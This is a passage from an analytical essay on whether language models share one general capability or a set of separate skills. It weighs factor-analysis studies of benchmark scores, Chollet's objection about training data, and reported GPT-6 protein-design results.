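Bhatia's puzzle solver could be used to test whether training on hard boards helps a model learn easy ones. Someone could train it further on easy boards, train a new model on easy boards alone, and compare how many examples each one needs. If the experienced model needs far fewer, much of what it learned from hard boards was useful. Researchers could also compare language models with and without long training in mathematics, using a task that neither has practiced. If the model with that training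 needed far fewer examples, that would be evidence against separate skills, even if it had scored zero on the new task beforehand. The two models might instead need about the same number, if the earlier training had taught little beyond the questions it used. The narrow early fix for "strawberry" seems to have been training of that kind.

On No Priors, Karpathy also predicted more specialized models, much as different animals have brains suited to different ways of life. If skills were entirely separate, a model for mathematicians could discard every other skill without getting worse at mathematics. But Karpathy expects a small specialist to keep the cognitive core, and admits that few specialists have appeared so far. One difficulty is that engineers do not yet have a mature method for training a model further in one area without losing abilities in others. Such losses suggest that different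 skills depend on some of the same connections in the network, but not necessarily on a common ability, since training one skill could also overwrite an unrelated skill stored in the same connections.

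## The case for one general capacity

### Breadth, and whether training data can buy it

People who see one general capacity behind the skills of language models often start with the range of tasks a single model can do. Krakauer recounts that Bubeck and colleagues, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), showed that GPT-4 could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and claimed that it had a form of general intelligence. This success is some evidence that the model uses a common ability across these fields, since separate skills should do badly on unfamiliar tasks.

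The best-known objection predates GPT-4. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data even if the system has no general ability to reason. A model with enough skills acquired this way would also look broadly capable. A task can be new to the person who wrote it and still resemble thousands of examples in a model's training text. Mitchell described GPT-4's much worse results on programming problems published after its training text ended, and these results show that Chollet's worry was justified.

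A case from November 2026 bears on this objection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialized biology models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it can attach to. In the first laboratory trial, GPT-6.2 used the structures of five target proteins to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to them. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

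In a second trial, the general-purpose model itself rewrote the binding-loop sequences of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached to the target. This was probably an easier task because the model was altering existing antibodies.

Skill at chatting and programming alone seems unlikely to produce working proteins, so the results favor some shared ability. They don't refute Chollet, because outsiders can't tell how much protein data OpenAI used in training. According to the Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI warns that memorization may have affected some of its computer-based protein benchmarks. The model can't have memorized designs that didn't exist before, but a narrow, practiced skill can also handle new cases, as Bhatia's puzzle solver did with new boards. The models were also weak at a closely related task,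 predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence.

Chollet's standard for intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to do something new, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of progress on that too. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on Chollet's ideas. Kamradt called the model a step change both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. His assessment is relevant to Chollet's standard, but a tester's endorsement in a product announcement is much less useful than the scores behind it.

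### Gaps around a shared core

Those who believe that AI models have one general capacity still have to explain why the models' skills are so uneven. They usually attribute the gaps to something outside that capacity. A model may be generally capable but lack the inputs, memory or feedback that a task requires, just as a clever person can't improve at a job if nobody ever mentions their mistakes.

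The idea of one general capacity is easiest to defend when a model fails because it lacks the necessary input. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, remark that nobody should expect models trained only on text to solve spatial puzzles. Letter counting is similar, since the model never receives the letters. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage fits the explanation that the model lacks the memory the task requires.

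If this explanation is right, a gap should close quickly once someone supplies what was missing. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4 could not take in images and scored 0 out of 10 for vision on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. GPT-5 could take them in, but it scored only 4. So missing inputs explain only part of the original gap.

Feedback is the most ambiguous of the three, because what it shows depends on how much of it the model needs. Mollick's literature course supports the general view, because the model's quick corrections suggest that it already had most of the necessary ability. But feedback can also mean thousands of rewarded attempts at one kind of task. If every gap needs its own long run of training, then saying that the core only lacked feedback amounts to the modular view.

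### One factor across many models

One main argument for a general capacity is based on the breadth of a single model's skills, and the other applies Spearman's reasoning about schoolchildren to scores from many models.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind, analyzed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were largely positive and averaged 0.56, but three factors described them better than one. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variation, predicting the next word for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The factors were themselves correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, much like Thurstone's clusters. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain word prediction, so this training may have helped one ability and hurt the other. Burnell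 and colleagues advise caution, because 29 models is a small sample for this method and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac analysed far more models, using scores taken from a public collection in March 2024. After removing near-duplicates, they had 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people, and the models also showed a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Part of the difference between models and people is technical. Models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, so their scores contain less random error. The tests were also less varied than a human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed, and similar tests correlate more. Ilić and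 Gignac leave open whether the general factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

Later studies of better models have also found large general factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer's study of scores from 2019 to 2025, found a factor accounting for 90% of the variation on five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one accounting for 75% of the variation on ten benchmarks, and attributes this partly to many popular benchmarks measuring the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used the most recent data, from July 2026, to analyze 96 model configurations, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, but even these did not form a factor of their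 own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

| | Models | Tests | Variation the leading factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages come from different tests and somewhat different methods, so the differences between them mean little. The number of factors is also partly a choice, as Thurstone knew. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used 60 models and 44 benchmarks and, by Zhu's account, kept eight factors under a more generous rule.

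Another way to test for a single ability is to assume there is one and look at what it fails to predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model one capability number *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is 2 units higher and the steepness is 1, it scores 88%. Fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, this formula accounted on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The errors had a pattern, however. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

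The research group Epoch AI found the same thing by a different method. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the leading component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and that every benchmark counts positively towards it. The second component was only borderline significant. Scores on it rose with success at carrying out tasks on a computer and fell with success at vision and very advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this pattern as Claude's, and the five models that scored highest were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

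In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated eight abilities in six Google and OpenAI models from about 19,500 test questions. The models' ability profiles had nearly the same shape, with strengths in factual memory, language and social understanding and weaknesses in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. The profiles differed mainly in overall level, as one would expect if a single capacity raised or lowered all eight abilities.

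But a shared profile is weaker evidence than it looks. Prunty and colleagues rated each question's demands on a separate scale for each ability, and don't assume that a high demand on memory equals a high demand on planning. If the planning scale is stricter, every model will look weak at planning. Comparing models on the same ability avoids this problem, and the gaps between models were uneven across abilities. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was far ahead in planning, at 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best on a logarithmic scale, while the six models differed relatively little in knowledge and language.

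### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer accepts that there has been a strong general factor but argues that it is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, that factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began selling models trained to reason at length. If so, the case for one general capacity was strongest in 2023 and has been weakening since.

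The 64% figure is too weak to support that conclusion because it comes from only four models. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the leading factor would on average account for well over half the variation, since chance correlations are large in so small a group. Krakauer acknowledges that the standard significance test can't be applied to these four models. When he adds models one at a time in order of release and recalculates, the factor's share never falls below 90%. He argues that the many early models in the pool hide a late decline. This is possible, because a pool that ranges from very weak to very strong models will show a large general factor almost regardless of what the latest ones are like.

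Krakauer's better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models on five benchmarks. He argues that general progress over time can't explain the fall, because the models in each group came out within a few months of each other. That is true of the second group, released from April to September 2024, but the first covers about a year and includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2, the weakest model in the five-benchmark data.

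Average scores also rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second. When every model scores near the top of a test, random error accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlation between tests even if they measure exactly the same ability. Suppose two tests of the same ability each have random errors that typically amount to 2 points. The correlation between them is the variance (the squared spread) of the models' true scores, divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. If true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, the correlation is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. If they differ by only 2 points, it is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.50.

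Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that gains in one skill come with losses in others, but the average would be nearly the same without any such trade-off. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remaining scores are equally spread out on all five benchmarks, the average correlation is −1/4. Competition mathematics is still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. These pairings are more informative than the negative average, and they mean there are probably some narrower abilities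 under the general one.

The general factor may have weakened somewhat since 2023, but it is still dominant in Zhu's data from nearly two years later, which cover harder benchmarks and many more models.

### How separate skills could rise together

A large general factor could exist even if no skill helped any other. Suppose one company spends 1 unit of money on each of coding, mathematics and law, a second spends 2 units on each, and a third spends 3. Each unit adds 20 points in coding, 15 in mathematics and 10 in law, and spending on one skill doesn't improve the others. The companies' models score (20, 15, 10), (40, 30, 20) and (60, 45, 30). The correlation between any two skills is 1, only because the companies' budgets differ.

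Shared training text could have the same effect. Most companies use overlapping collections of internet text, and a larger or cleaner collection contains better material on law, medicine and programming. A model trained on it would improve in all three, even if it learned each from a different part of the text. Later models add to this effect because they benefit from more of everything.

Researchers have tried to subtract these influences. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the leading factor on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. When Zhu made a similar correction for release date, the leading factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall. Zhu also reports that when Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language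 model evaluations*, removed the improvement expected from a model's size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Date and size explain some of the general factor, but much of it remains, and that remainder could still come from differences in budget or data between companies. Correcting for date and size can also remove too much. Newer models may be better at everything because their developers found ways to improve a general ability, in which case subtracting the effect of release date would also subtract the ability researchers were looking for.

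### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities that each require their own work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

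AI has resembled each of them at different times. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that companies spend on practice tasks for particular industries might be stronger evidence, but training on those tasks could still improve models a lot at other things.

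Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they weren't trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Zhu came fairly close to this by predicting models' scores on each of twelve work-related benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores predicted about 77% of the differences between models. Using several factors raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A single number therefore predicts most of the differences, which fits the general-capacity view. But developers knew about these benchmarks and could have trained for all of them. A really unusual test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

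The answer matters for the pace of progress because, in a contingent world, developers would have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has any limit in principle and would still expect broad progress, but only while revenue and investment grow enough to cover the cost. Skills that few customers will pay for would be the last to improve.
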